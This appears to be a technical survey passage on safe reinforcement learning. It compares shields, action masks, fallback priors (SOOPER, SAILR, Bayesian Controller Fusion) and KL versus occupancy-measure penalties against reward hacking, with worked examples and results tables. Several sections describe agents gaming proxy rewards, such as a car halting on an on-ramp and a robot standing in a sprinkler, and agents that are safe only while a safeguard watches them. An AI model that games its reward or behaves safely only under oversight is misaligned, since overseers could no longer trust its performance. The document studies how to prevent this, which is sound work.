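A stronger requirement is that every episode stays within budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this as

P_π(Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ≤ d) = 1

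One way to enforce a per-episode limit, according to *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), is to include the remaining budget in the agent's state. If costs can't be negative and the budget is zero, the average and per-episode limits both ban any cost, because any costly episode with a nonzero probability would raise the average above zero.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the reward

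The case for a hard limit is strongest when even one violation is unacceptable, because a hard limit can guarantee that none occurs. In the cart example, the cart starts in the safe set, and braking from any safe state leads to another safe state, so the shield always has an action to allow. The shield allows only actions that lead to safe states, so the cart never leaves the safe set.

This argument doesn't depend on the reward or the policy, so it applies equally to an untrained policy, a well-trained one and one that has learned to hack its reward. At the warehouse junction with β = 1, raising the shortcut's reward from 2 to 10 would increase the robot's use of it from 2.8% to 98.9% under the designers' prior. If the shortcut were masked, the robot would never take it, whatever the reward. This difference matters most when the reward is a flawed proxy, because a more capable agent is more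 likely to find the behaviour that the proxy overvalues.

Other people can also check the guarantee. For positions 0 to 9, the cart's safe set contains only 40 combinations of position and speed, so a short program could test every allowed action. Checking a neural network's behaviour by reading its weights would be harder. Budgets share part of this advantage because they also keep safety separate from reward. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, argue that this separation prevents agents from earning high rewards through harmful behaviour, though this is true only if the constraints cover the harm.

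### What protection costs in performance

Krasowski and colleagues tested three kinds of protection on a simulated drone that had to hover at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it. Replacement swapped unsafe actions for random safe ones, projection swapped them for the closest safe action, and masking let the agent choose only from safe actions. They trained each version ten times. The table shows average results in 30 test episodes after training, for the basic version of each method. Rewards closer to zero are better, and TD3 is another algorithm for continuous actions.

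| Algorithm | Violation rate without protection | Reward without protection | Reward with replacement | Reward with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.96 | −0.88 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 |

Every protected agent had a violation rate of zero. This confirms that the methods worked as designed, but it was expected because the researchers knew the dynamics and the limits on the disturbances. The performance results are more informative. Protection greatly improved the rewards of the three continuous agents, which were rarely safe without it. The discrete PPO agent had no violations in these tests even without protection, and adding protection lowered its reward, slightly with replacement and much more with projection.

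Replacement performed best on average across the five algorithms the researchers tested. Masking did well with TD3 (a reward of −0.16) but poorly with continuous PPO (−0.43). For continuous actions, the mask could represent only a box of safe actions, so it may have excluded many other safe actions. Protected agents also performed better than unprotected ones early in training and usually learned at least as quickly, perhaps because they had fewer actions to explore.

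An agent that behaves safely under a filter may not have learned to behave safely without it. After training, the filter still changed 52% of the soft actor-critic agent's actions with projection, compared with 5% with replacement. Designers therefore can't assume they can remove the filter once training ends.

Penalising the agent whenever the filter intervenes can reduce this dependence. For continuous PPO with random replacement, a penalty improved the reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and cut the share of replaced actions from 23% to 10%. Krasowski and colleagues recommend such penalties but warn that they could fail in other environments because of reward hacking.

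*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why projection can slow learning. If the highest safe speed is 2, a filter turns proposals of 3, 5 and 10 into the same action. All three earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell that 3 was the closest. The researchers call this action aliasing. They compared two solutions on four simulated tasks. One treats the filter as part of the environment, and the other builds it into the policy so that the learning algorithm can calculate how changing the proposed action would affect the safe one.

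With TD3, the built-in filter usually did worse at first, and some training runs failed to converge. Adding a term that penalised unsafe proposals fixed this. When both approaches used a penalty, the built-in filter matched or beat the other on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. However, in a navigation task where the shortest safe route passed close to obstacles, penalties slightly reduced the performance of another algorithm, A2C. Penalising unsafe proposals can discourage the agent from going near the limit, even when the best safe action is right at the boundary.

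### Unlisted dangers

A hard limit protects only against dangers that someone has thought to list. The cart's safe set excludes only the cliff, so it would not protect a worker standing at position 5. Designers still have to specify what they want, but now in the constraints rather than the reward, and an agent under strong pressure to maximize reward may find whatever they left out.

Supporters can reply that constraints are often easier to write than rewards, because a constraint only has to identify some behaviours as unacceptable, while a reward has to rank every behaviour the agent might choose between. This argument is strong for falls and collisions, which engineers can describe in terms of positions and speeds. It is less convincing for considerate driving, where a list of forbidden actions would be about as hard to write as a reward. Krasowski and colleagues note that most research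 covers simple goals such as staying stable or avoiding obstacles, while real traffic rules are more complex.

Even a guarantee about collisions may not rule out every crash. Some guarantees for autonomous vehicles cover only "legal safety", which excludes unavoidable accidents caused by other road users.

### Wrong models and lost opportunities

The guarantee also depends on the model being right. Suppose the cart's floor is sometimes wet, so the cart may slide one extra position on any step when it moves. The original safe set includes position 6 at speed 3, because the cart can stop in time from there on a dry floor. But if it slides on both steps, braking takes it to 9 and then to 11.

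Designers can allow for this by planning for the worst case. A braking cart with a speed of at least 1 keeps moving for v − 1 steps, so the new safe set is

x + v(v − 1)/2 + (v − 1) ≤ 9

At speed 3, the cart now has to be at position 4 or below, instead of 6 or below. The model can be much simpler than reality as long as it includes everything that could happen. Krasowski and colleagues add that it must also include possible sensor errors, since a filter can't make the right decision if it receives the wrong position. If designers can't put a bound on the possible errors, they can't provide a hard guarantee.

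Wider margins can exclude the best policy. If the only reward is at position 9, the cart can no longer reach it even on a dry floor, because any move that normally ends at 9 could slide to 10 if the floor were wet. If the floor is never wet, the designers lose the whole reward without gaining any safety. In the extreme case, a car stays parked at the side of the road forever. Better measurements of the floor would let designers reduce the margin, and Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, expands what the agent may do as it learns more about the dynamics.

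The safe set is also harder to calculate for more complex systems. Krasowski and colleagues report that one of the most general methods, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes impractical beyond about four state variables, fewer than the six that describe their drone. Other methods scale better but can handle only certain shapes of safe set. Pranger and Könighofer's software works only for small state spaces, and someone has to write the model for anything other than its ready-made grid worlds. Engineers often build a simpler model that keeps only the features relevant to safety. The cart's shield, for example, needs the cart's position and speed but not its cargo or destination. Simplification works well when a few measurements determine the danger, but designers have to know which ones.

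## Can the agent be kept safe while it is still learning?

A shield can keep an agent safe from its first action onward, but only if designers have a model of what its actions might do. Often they have no such model and want the agent to learn the dynamics by trial and error. An action prior can encode cautious behaviour without a model, so it seems a natural substitute, but how much it protects the agent during training depends on how the agent uses it.

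### A penalty comes after the action

Suppose the warehouse robot starts training with a policy that picks among its three actions at random, so it takes the shortcut across the work floor on one trip in three. This policy is about 1.27 nats from the designers' prior, so with β = 1, training subtracts 1.27 from its score. Later updates make the shortcut less likely, but only after the robot has already crossed the floor. A robot that started with the prior as its policy would cross on 1% of trips, and training would raise this towards the optimum of 2.8%.

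A KL penalty changes the training objective, but it doesn't block an action that the current policy chooses. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection to KL-regularised training and argues that a robot's prior should directly influence the actions it takes while exploring.

### Sharing control with a hand-built controller

Engineers have written conventional controllers for many robot tasks, and these are often safe but inefficient. Rana and colleagues let such a controller share control with the learned policy. Each proposes a bell curve over actions, with mean μ and variance σ² for the policy and μ₀ and σ₀² for the controller. Multiplying the curves and rescaling the result gives a new bell curve, from which the robot samples its action:

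μ_mix = (μσ₀² + μ₀σ²) / (σ² + σ₀²)

σ²_mix = σ²σ₀² / (σ² + σ₀²)

The more certain proposal, the one with the smaller standard deviation, has more influence. For example, if the controller proposes a speed of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the policy proposes 0.9, the combined mean depends on how familiar the place is. It is 0.27 in an unfamiliar place, where the policy's standard deviation is 1.5, and 0.87 in a familiar place, where the policy's standard deviation is 0.1.

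To measure the policy's uncertainty, Rana and colleagues train ten agents from different random starting points and combine their outputs. The combined variance is large where those outputs differ, usually in states the agents have rarely visited. The controller always produces the same output in a given state, so the method estimates its spread from the effect of sensor noise on that output. It also sets a minimum standard deviation, which was usually the value used in practice.

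In a navigation task with speeds between −1 and 1, setting the minimum between 0.5 and 1 worked best. With much lower values, the controller dominated and the agent failed to learn. With higher values, the controller had too little influence to help. But a minimum of 0.5 still allows risky actions. In the unfamiliar place described above, about 9% of the sampled speeds would exceed the policy's proposal of 0.9.

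Rana and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, a wheeled robot had to cross an arena full of obstacles. In the second, a robot arm had to reach a target while keeping its joints in positions from which it could easily move in any direction. The learned policies improved on the controllers' performance by 116% on the first task and 282% on the second. A KL-regularised agent improved by 21% on the first task and didn't learn the second.

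The evidence on safety during training comes mainly from a navigation test with one fixed start and goal. The robot that shared control had no collisions, while robots trained with the other prior-based methods had several. The KL-regularised robot collided less than most of the others, so the penalty seems to have offered some protection while making the final policy worse.

The trained policies then ran on real robots without further learning. The policy alone crashed on both routes through a cluttered office, while the controller finished them in 274 and 277 seconds and the combination in 135 and 117. With the robot arm, the controller and the combination both succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 78.6% for the policy alone. Sharing control clearly helped when the robots met unfamiliar states, but these tests don't show whether it keeps a robot safe during learning, because they took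 place afterwards.

The method has no safety proof, and Rana and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. Early in training, all ten networks may produce values close to zero, so their agreement looks like confidence. The method can also average two confident proposals that conflict. If the controller steers left around a pillar and the policy steers right, the average may go straight into the pillar. The controller itself also has to be safe. One that headed straight for the goal and ignored obstacles still sped up learning, but it was prone to collisions.

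### A budget for cautious exploration

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, also relies on a cautious policy, but adds an explicit rule for when that policy must take control. The designers set costs and a budget, d, as in the constrained decision processes described earlier. They also supply a prior policy, trained in a simulator or from recorded data, that should stay within the budget. SOOPER uses this policy as a fallback and does not penalise the agent for departing from it.

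The agent learns a model of the dynamics as it goes. Before each action, it uses the model to predict the cost of taking that action and then following the prior for the rest of the episode. It adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain, which gives a pessimistic estimate, Q_c(s,a). The agent carries out its chosen action only if

cost so far + γᵗ Q_c(s,a) < d

Otherwise the prior takes over until the episode ends.

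Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a race car has a cost budget of 10 and has used 4 of it. For a pass close to an obstacle, the model predicts a further cost of 3, and its uncertainty adds 2. The total is 9, so the car goes ahead. At full speed, the model also predicts 3, but it has less data at such speeds, so its uncertainty adds 5. The total of 12 exceeds the budget, so the prior takes over. If later data reduce that uncertainty to 1, the total falls to 8 and the car may pass at full speed.

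The rule works for the same reason as the safe set of the cart near the cliff, which allowed only moves that left the cart able to brake in time. A SOOPER agent can take an action only if it could still switch to the prior afterwards without exceeding its safety limit.

### Learning to outperform the prior

A fallback alone doesn't teach the agent to manage without it, so SOOPER trains the policy in episodes simulated by its learned model, where the agent can try dangerous actions without harm. An episode ends as soon as the rule would switch to the prior. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of the total reward the prior would collect from that point.

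If the prior would earn at least 20 and the agent could earn 35 by driving on within the rule, training favours driving on. If the agent could earn only 15, handing over to the prior is better. In experiments without these early endings, the agent got no signal that it was triggering the prior, and it kept incurring high costs on two tasks. With the early endings, it used the prior less and less as training continued.

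The simulated reward also includes a bonus for visiting states and actions where the model is uncertain. Like other novelty bonuses, it helps the agent find better behaviour. It also widens the range of actions the rule permits, because new data shrink the uncertainty penalty in Q_c. The best policy may be safe but look unsafe at first, and an agent that went only where it already expected high rewards might never collect the data needed to correct that estimate.

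*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method from the same group, also combines optimism about unknown dynamics with pessimism about safety. Its agent is proven to stay safe while learning and to find a near-optimal policy in finite time. But it explores first without regard to the task reward, so it may perform poorly until that phase ends, whereas SOOPER explores and pursues the reward at the same time.

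### The two theorems and their assumptions

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The guarantee limits the average cost, so an individual episode can still exceed the budget by chance. Guaranteeing that the agent avoids particular states with high probability remains future work.

The second theorem bounds regret, the difference between the return of the best policy that meets the budget and the return the agent gets. Total regret over N episodes grows more slowly than N, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. If the total grew as √N, for example, going from 100 episodes to 10,000 would multiply the total by 10 and divide the average by 10. The bound also contains a term for how much there is to learn about the dynamics, and this term has to grow slowly enough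 for the average to shrink towards zero.

Both results depend on several assumptions:

- **A calibrated model.** With high probability, the true dynamics lie within the model's error bars for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried.
- **Smooth dynamics.** Small changes in state or action can cause only limited changes in the next state, the reward and the cost, and the designers know those limits. The dynamics must also be regular enough for data from one state to be informative about similar ones.
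- **Simple noise.** Random disturbances follow a bell curve, add to the next state and are independent from one step to the next.
- **A safe prior.** From the starting states, the prior stays within the budget under all dynamics that the designers initially consider plausible. From every state, it must also cost no more than the best policy would.

The proofs also assume that the prior's actions follow a bell curve cut off at the limits of the action range, that the best policy leaves some of the budget unused, and that its action probabilities aren't too concentrated. The main analysis treats the reward and cost functions as known for simplicity, though Wendl and colleagues explain how to extend it to learned ones.

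The last part of the assumption about the prior matters for performance. Suppose a car could safely overtake on a narrow road, but the prior would drive badly if it had to take over halfway. The agent may then never overtake, because it couldn't safely hand over control during the manoeuvre. In such cases, SOOPER can settle on the best policy that always allows a safe handover to the prior, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

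Cliff edges and sudden collisions also fit poorly with the assumption of smooth dynamics. The practical version of SOOPER estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and these estimates aren't guaranteed to be calibrated. The theorems therefore give reasons to expect the method to work, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### Results in simulation and on a real car

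In the main experiments, the agent received a prior trained under different physics from those it then faced. The five tasks included walking, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving around obstacles. In the driving task, the prior came from a model of the car that ignored how the tyres interact with the ground. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout training on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any competing method that also met the constraint. The measured costs are averages over 128 episodes, so these results, like the theorem, don't rule out individual episodes that exceed the budget.

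SOOPER also learned to swing up the pole from three small greyscale images at a time. It stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible performance. In a navigation task, it started with a prior trained on two million recorded steps and again outperformed the competing methods without breaking the constraint.

The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Its controls updated 60 times a second, with delays in both the steering and the position measurements. The prior came from a simulator, and the car continued learning on the track. Across five runs, it ended with about twice the prior's reward and met the constraint throughout. It also improved safely from a prior trained on roughly ten minutes of real driving data.

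These are unusually good results for learning on a fast physical machine. However, the constraint weighted each tyre hit by the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted for little and the car could meet the constraint without avoiding all contact.

### Correcting violations after they happen

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with two standard ways of handling a cost budget. The first, Primal-Dual, is the Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty on costs while the agent is over budget. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) introduced the second, which estimates the current policy's cost at each update. If the estimate exceeds the budget by more than a small tolerance, the update reduces the cost. Otherwise, it increases the reward.

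CRPO reacts faster because it has no penalty weight to adjust. Under Primal-Dual, that weight can stay high long after the agent is back within budget, which slows learning. CRPO also guarantees a bound on how far the resulting policy exceeds the budget. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of updates, so 100 times as many updates cut it to a tenth. But CRPO starts reducing costs only after a policy has gone over budget. That may be acceptable when the cost is motor wear or a simulated fall, but not when it is an injury.

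Wendl and colleagues tested a combination of the two approaches, using CRPO to train the policy and SOOPER's rule to decide when the prior should take over. This version keeps the safety guarantee, but it learned more slowly and performed worse than SOOPER.

### Safe in training, unsafe afterwards

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces the third competitor, SAILR, which aims to produce a policy that remains safe without its safeguard. The safeguard is a backup policy that takes over whenever the agent's action would raise the probability of failure by more than a threshold η, compared with following the backup immediately. Suppose η is one percentage point. If the backup would fail 2% of the time and the agent's action would raise this to 5%, the backup takes over. If the backup would fail 90% of the time and the agent's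 action would lower this to 60%, the agent keeps control. A rule based only on the total risk of the agent's action could hand control to the backup in the second case, even though the backup is more likely to fail.

The backup therefore has to be safe only from the starting states. If the risk estimates are accurate, the discounted probability of failure during training is at most the backup's own probability plus η/(1 − γ). For a backup that fails 1% of the time, with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.0001, the limit is 2%. Raising η to 0.001 raises the limit to 11%, because small increases in risk add up over many steps.

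Training treats each intervention as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1. Wagener and colleagues prove that a near-optimal policy under this scheme is almost as safe as the backup, even when it runs without the safeguard. In their experiments on two simulated robots, SAILR caused far fewer violations during training than standard methods for constrained problems.

One of their own tests shows how training records can mislead. They trained a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights. A simple rule predicted the height after the next action and reset the robot if the predicted height was out of range. The robot had no violations in training, but it was consistently unsafe without the rule. When they replaced the rule with one that planned several steps ahead, the final policies were safe.

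Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule probably failed because in some states it would intervene whatever the robot did. In the cart example, a rule that looks only one step ahead would let the cart reach position 8 at speed 3, where every action leads over the cliff. During training, the rule would then intervene and the cart would lose 1 point. If the reward for speed outweighs that loss, the agent can learn to drive this way, and it will go over the cliff once the designers remove the rule. The proof for SAILR therefore requires that the agent always has at least one action that won't trigger an intervention.

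Designers can avoid this problem by keeping the safeguard in deployment. SOOPER's guarantee covers the learned policy together with its fallback. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same safety filter in training and deployment, so that robots learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. This works only if the safeguard remains available, and a filter that depends on a large computer or a human supervisor may be available only in the laboratory.

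Conversely, a method can produce a safe system but need accidents to train it. *FAITH* (2026) trains its safety filter on stored experience and keeps earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe moments so that the filter doesn't forget them as the policy changes. That makes sense in a simulator, but on a real machine someone would have to pay for the accidents. According to *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), methods that apply constraints only during training don't ensure that the finished policy satisfies them in every state.

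### What designers have to know in advance

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some prior knowledge of the dynamics. If anything might happen, even standing still could be dangerous. Approaches to safe learning differ in what prior knowledge they require and what they can guarantee with it.

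| Approach | What it needs before training | Guarantee during learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A prior that gives dangerous actions zero probability, and a policy that starts within its support | None if the prior allows dangerous actions |
| Entropy or novelty bonus | A simulator, or surroundings where no mistake is permanent | None of its own |
| Bayesian Controller Fusion | A safe controller and reliable uncertainty estimates | None proved |
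| Primal-Dual and CRPO | Designers who can accept violations while training | None |
| SAILR | A backup that is safe from the start, and cautious risk estimates | A limit on the probability of failure |
| SOOPER | A safe prior, a calibrated model and smooth dynamics | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability |
| Mask or shield for "never" | A safe starting state and a model that covers every possible outcome | No violations |

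Vignola and colleagues, who include several of SOOPER's developers, also criticise methods like it for being too cautious and for needing carefully tuned exploration bonuses. Their alternative draws many possible versions of the dynamics from the learned model and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter budget in all of them. The safety guarantee depends on at least one version being close to the true dynamics. If each had a 5% chance of being close, 90 versions would include a close one with 99% probability. A formal guarantee can require a very large number of versions, though far fewer were enough in practice. The agent has no exploration bonus and explores only when the policy that looks best wouldn't provide enough information.

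This method, too, needs at least one policy that is safe under all the dynamics that designers consider plausible at the start. For SOOPER's main simulated experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained the priors across simulators with varied physics and added a cost wherever the simulators' predictions disagreed. The resulting caution was enough for some conditions the priors had never encountered. SOOPER stayed within its budget when random disturbances shifted actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though these disturbances violated the assumption about noise.

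Greater uncertainty calls for a more cautious prior, which can slow learning. If a car might be on either dry tarmac or ice, the only policy that is safe on both may be to stay parked. The car could still creep forward as long as it could stop safely, but such a prior wouldn't help it learn where to go. Wendl and colleagues found a similar effect in a navigation task with a small goal. A robot whose backup only braked met the constraint, but it learned more slowly than one whose prior had already learned to reach a larger goal. When the researchers used that prior only as a fallback and trained the policy from scratch, the robot did not learn the task within 200 episodes.

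## Does staying close in actions keep the outcomes close?

A KL penalty compares the agent's choices with the prior's in one state at a time, but designers mostly care about where those choices lead. Slight changes in each choice can add up over hundreds of steps and take the agent somewhere very different.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a warehouse robot passes an open stairwell at each of 200 steps and can't climb back out if it falls in. The prior turns into the stairwell with probability 0.001 per step, and the trained policy does so with probability 0.01. The divergence at each step is

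KL(π||π0) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.023 − 0.009 ≈ 0.014 nats

This looks negligible. But the chance of falling at some point rises from 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%, to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

The robot faces this choice about 87 times on average before it falls or finishes, so the penalty also adds up, to about 1.2 nats. With β = 1, a single proxy reward of 1.8 for entering the stairwell would make this policy score higher than the prior.

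The total also limits how far the probabilities of outcomes can shift, because the divergence between two distributions over outcomes can't exceed the divergence between the distributions over trajectories that produce them. A total of 1.2 nats lets an 18% chance of falling rise to about 90%. If the chance under the prior were 0.02%, the same total would let it rise to at most about 20%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, the penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction, so it guarantees that hacking stays rare only if hacking is rare under the prior and the divergence is small.

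A penalty on actions can also be too strict. If the prior passes a pillar on the left 99% of the time, a robot that always passes on the right incurs a penalty of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even though both routes end in the same place.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures instead of actions. They assume a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the state-action pairs that are common under the prior. The correlation, r, is the average product of the two rewards over state-action pairs drawn from the prior's occupancy measure, after each reward is standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, σ. It has to be above zero.

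They measure the distance between occupancy measures with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(μ_π||μ_π0) = Σ (μ_π(s,a) − μ_π0(s,a))² / μ_π0(s,a)

With J scaled by 1 − γ, so that it equals the average reward over the occupancy measure, they prove that

[J(π, R_true) − J(π0, R_true)] / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × {[J(π, R_proxy) − J(π0, R_proxy)] / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)}

The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward, plus a remainder. Under the prior, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². A policy that visits different states can raise that mean by at most the remainder's standard deviation times √χ². Any further gain in the proxy must come from an increase in the true reward.

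Suppose training raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations and χ² is 1. If r is 0.8, the true reward must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If r is 0.3, the true reward may have fallen by up to about 0.18 standard deviations.

To make the bound as high as possible, the agent maximises

J(π, R_proxy) − β√χ², with β = σ_proxy √(1 − r²)

Here β is the price per unit of √χ² instead of per nat. A weaker correlation calls for a larger β.

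The theorem applies only to policies that stay within the state-action pairs the prior visits, and it doesn't guarantee improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where some policy would raise both rewards, yet no policy makes the bound positive. In those environments, an agent that follows the bound avoids reward hacking but may learn nothing useful.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* calculates the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation. If p is the standardised gain in the proxy, the standardised gain in the true reward is at least

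rp − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − p²)

In the example with r = 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.38 to 0.46. The paper's Max-Min method trains the agent to maximise this quantity.

### Why penalising actions gives no such bound

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in this way. The result covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, and any strictly increasing function of them. For each such penalty, some environment has a policy that scores higher than the prior on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

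The environment in the proof has a good state and a bad state. Every step in the good state earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1, and the bad state reverses the two. The agent can move from the good state to the bad one but never back. Two other states, where the rewards agree and the agent's actions change nothing, keep the overall correlation between the rewards positive. The prior leaves the good state with probability 1 − γ per step, and the new policy doubles that probability.

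With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.5, the change raises the total discounted proxy reward by about 8.3 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. The total discounted KL divergence is only about 0.033 nats, so β would have to exceed 250 for the penalty to outweigh the gain. With γ = 0.999, the divergence is almost the same but the gain is ten times as large, and β would have to exceed about 2,600. The penalty applies only while the agent is in the good state, whereas the agent collects the proxy reward at every step after it leaves.

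The occupancy penalty accounts for those later steps. With γ = 0.99, the standardised proxy gain is 0.083 and the penalty is about 0.145, so the agent scores higher by keeping the prior's behaviour.

The proof fixes the penalty first and then constructs an environment where it fails, so a designer who tunes β for one environment may still succeed. But a weight that works in one environment may not work in another, especially if the new task lasts longer.

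### Why chi-squared punishes rare outcomes harder

Both divergences are averages over the pairs that the new policy visits:

KL(μ_π||μ_π0) = E_π[ln(μ_π/μ_π0)]

χ²(μ_π||μ_π0) = E_π[μ_π/μ_π0 − 1]

If the policy visits a pair 1,000 times as often as the prior does, each visit counts as ln 1,000, or about 6.9, in the first average and as 999 in the second.

The warehouse robot could shift its time between two halves of the building from 50–50 to 60–40, or it could raise its time on a staircase from 0.001% to 1%. The KL divergence is 0.020 for the first change and 0.059 for the second, so a KL penalty is about three times as large for the staircase. The values of √χ² are 0.20 and 3.2, so a √χ² penalty is about 16 times as large for the staircase. The heavier √χ² penalty is useful against reward hacking because there is no reason to trust the proxy in places the robot hardly ever goes under the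 prior. However, the penalty would be just as heavy if the staircase led to a better way of doing the job.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments, each with a proxy that an agent can hack:

- **Traffic.** Average speed is again the proxy for a short commute. Without a penalty, an autonomous car stops on the on-ramp forever, so that traffic on the highway never has to let anyone merge.
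- **Pandemic.** The agent sets the level of lockdown restrictions, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose.** The agent gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures their health risk, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- **Language model.** A small reward model serves as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants in a grid world. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered.

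They trained five agents for each penalty at each of several weights. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight, and higher is better. "State" penalties compare only which states the policies visit, and "state-action" penalties also compare the actions they take there.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
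| Prior, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
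| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The glucose results fit the compounding argument best. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the prior each time, so its actions stay close to the prior's, but the patient's glucose still drifts far outside the healthy range. Even at its best weight, the action KL penalty left the agent slightly worse than the prior. The state-action χ² penalty closed 86% of the gap between the prior and an agent trained on the true reward.

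In the traffic environment, penalising actions alone worked well. The action KL penalty closed about 70% of the gap, compared with 84% for the state-action χ² penalty. The state χ² penalty barely improved on the prior, and the state KL penalty was unreliable. Its median was −1.34 thousand, but the standard deviation across runs was 22.6 thousand, which suggests that some runs still hacked the proxy. The theorem covers state penalties only when the rewards don't depend on the action.

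In the pandemic task, penalties on state occupancy worked better than penalties on state-action occupancy, and among the state penalties, KL did better than χ². But even the best result closed only about a fifth of the gap. An occupancy penalty can therefore prevent a collapse without achieving most of the possible improvement.

These comparisons also make every method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers picked each weight by its true reward, which a designer wouldn't know. In the glucose task, the state-action χ² penalty beat the prior for weights from 0.005 to 0.025. At 0.0025 the agent scored −93.3 thousand, and at 0.05 it scored −113.3 thousand. The score at 0.05 is surprising, because in theory too large a weight can limit the agent's improvement over the prior but can't make it worse than the prior. The likely cause is that training only approximates the objective.

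### Single answers and longer tasks

The table has no separate occupancy results for the language model because the two kinds of penalty coincide there. If the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, the model can't influence which states occur, so its occupancy measure differs from the prior's only through its answers. The KL penalties coincide even if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

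Small changes still compound within an answer, and several recent papers address this when limiting how much a language model may change in one training update. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the length of the answer, T, plays the role of 1/(1 − γ) in discounted tasks. According to *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the error in the classical guarantees grows with T², so going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies it by 10,000, and the guarantees become useless for long tasks. The paper proves tighter guarantees by applying the limit to whole answers instead of single tokens.

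*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that changing an early token affects more of the text. Its method limits change more strictly at early tokens and also caps the drift accumulated so far. All three papers measure distance from a recent version of the policy, but the same arithmetic applies to a fixed prior.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to give different results for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. For an agent that manages a database, the important outcome is the condition of the database. Many different sequences of commands can leave it in the same condition, and a single short command can delete everything in it. A penalty on the agent's text would penalize harmless differences in wording and could be very small for the command that deletes everything.

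### Estimating where the agent goes

An action penalty is easy to calculate, because both policies give the probability of each action directly. Nobody can read off an occupancy measure in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train another network, the discriminator, to tell whether a state-action pair came from the policy or the prior. A perfectly trained discriminator would output

d(s,a) = ln [μ_π(s,a) / μ_π0(s,a)]

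The algorithm then subtracts (β/√χ²) exp(d(s,a)) from the reward for each step and trains the policy on the result. It repeats both stages as the policy changes.

Exponentiating the discriminator's output magnifies any error in it. Laidlaw and colleagues capped the deduction because training without a cap failed with numerical errors. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed little. They also compared the discriminator's estimates with exact values in the glucose task and found them accurate.

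*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports a less favourable result. In the traffic task, the original discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout training. A network that always guesses 50–50 has a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, so this one had learned almost nothing. With many more updates, the loss fell below 0.2, and the policy spent about half as much time in state-action pairs that the prior never visits.

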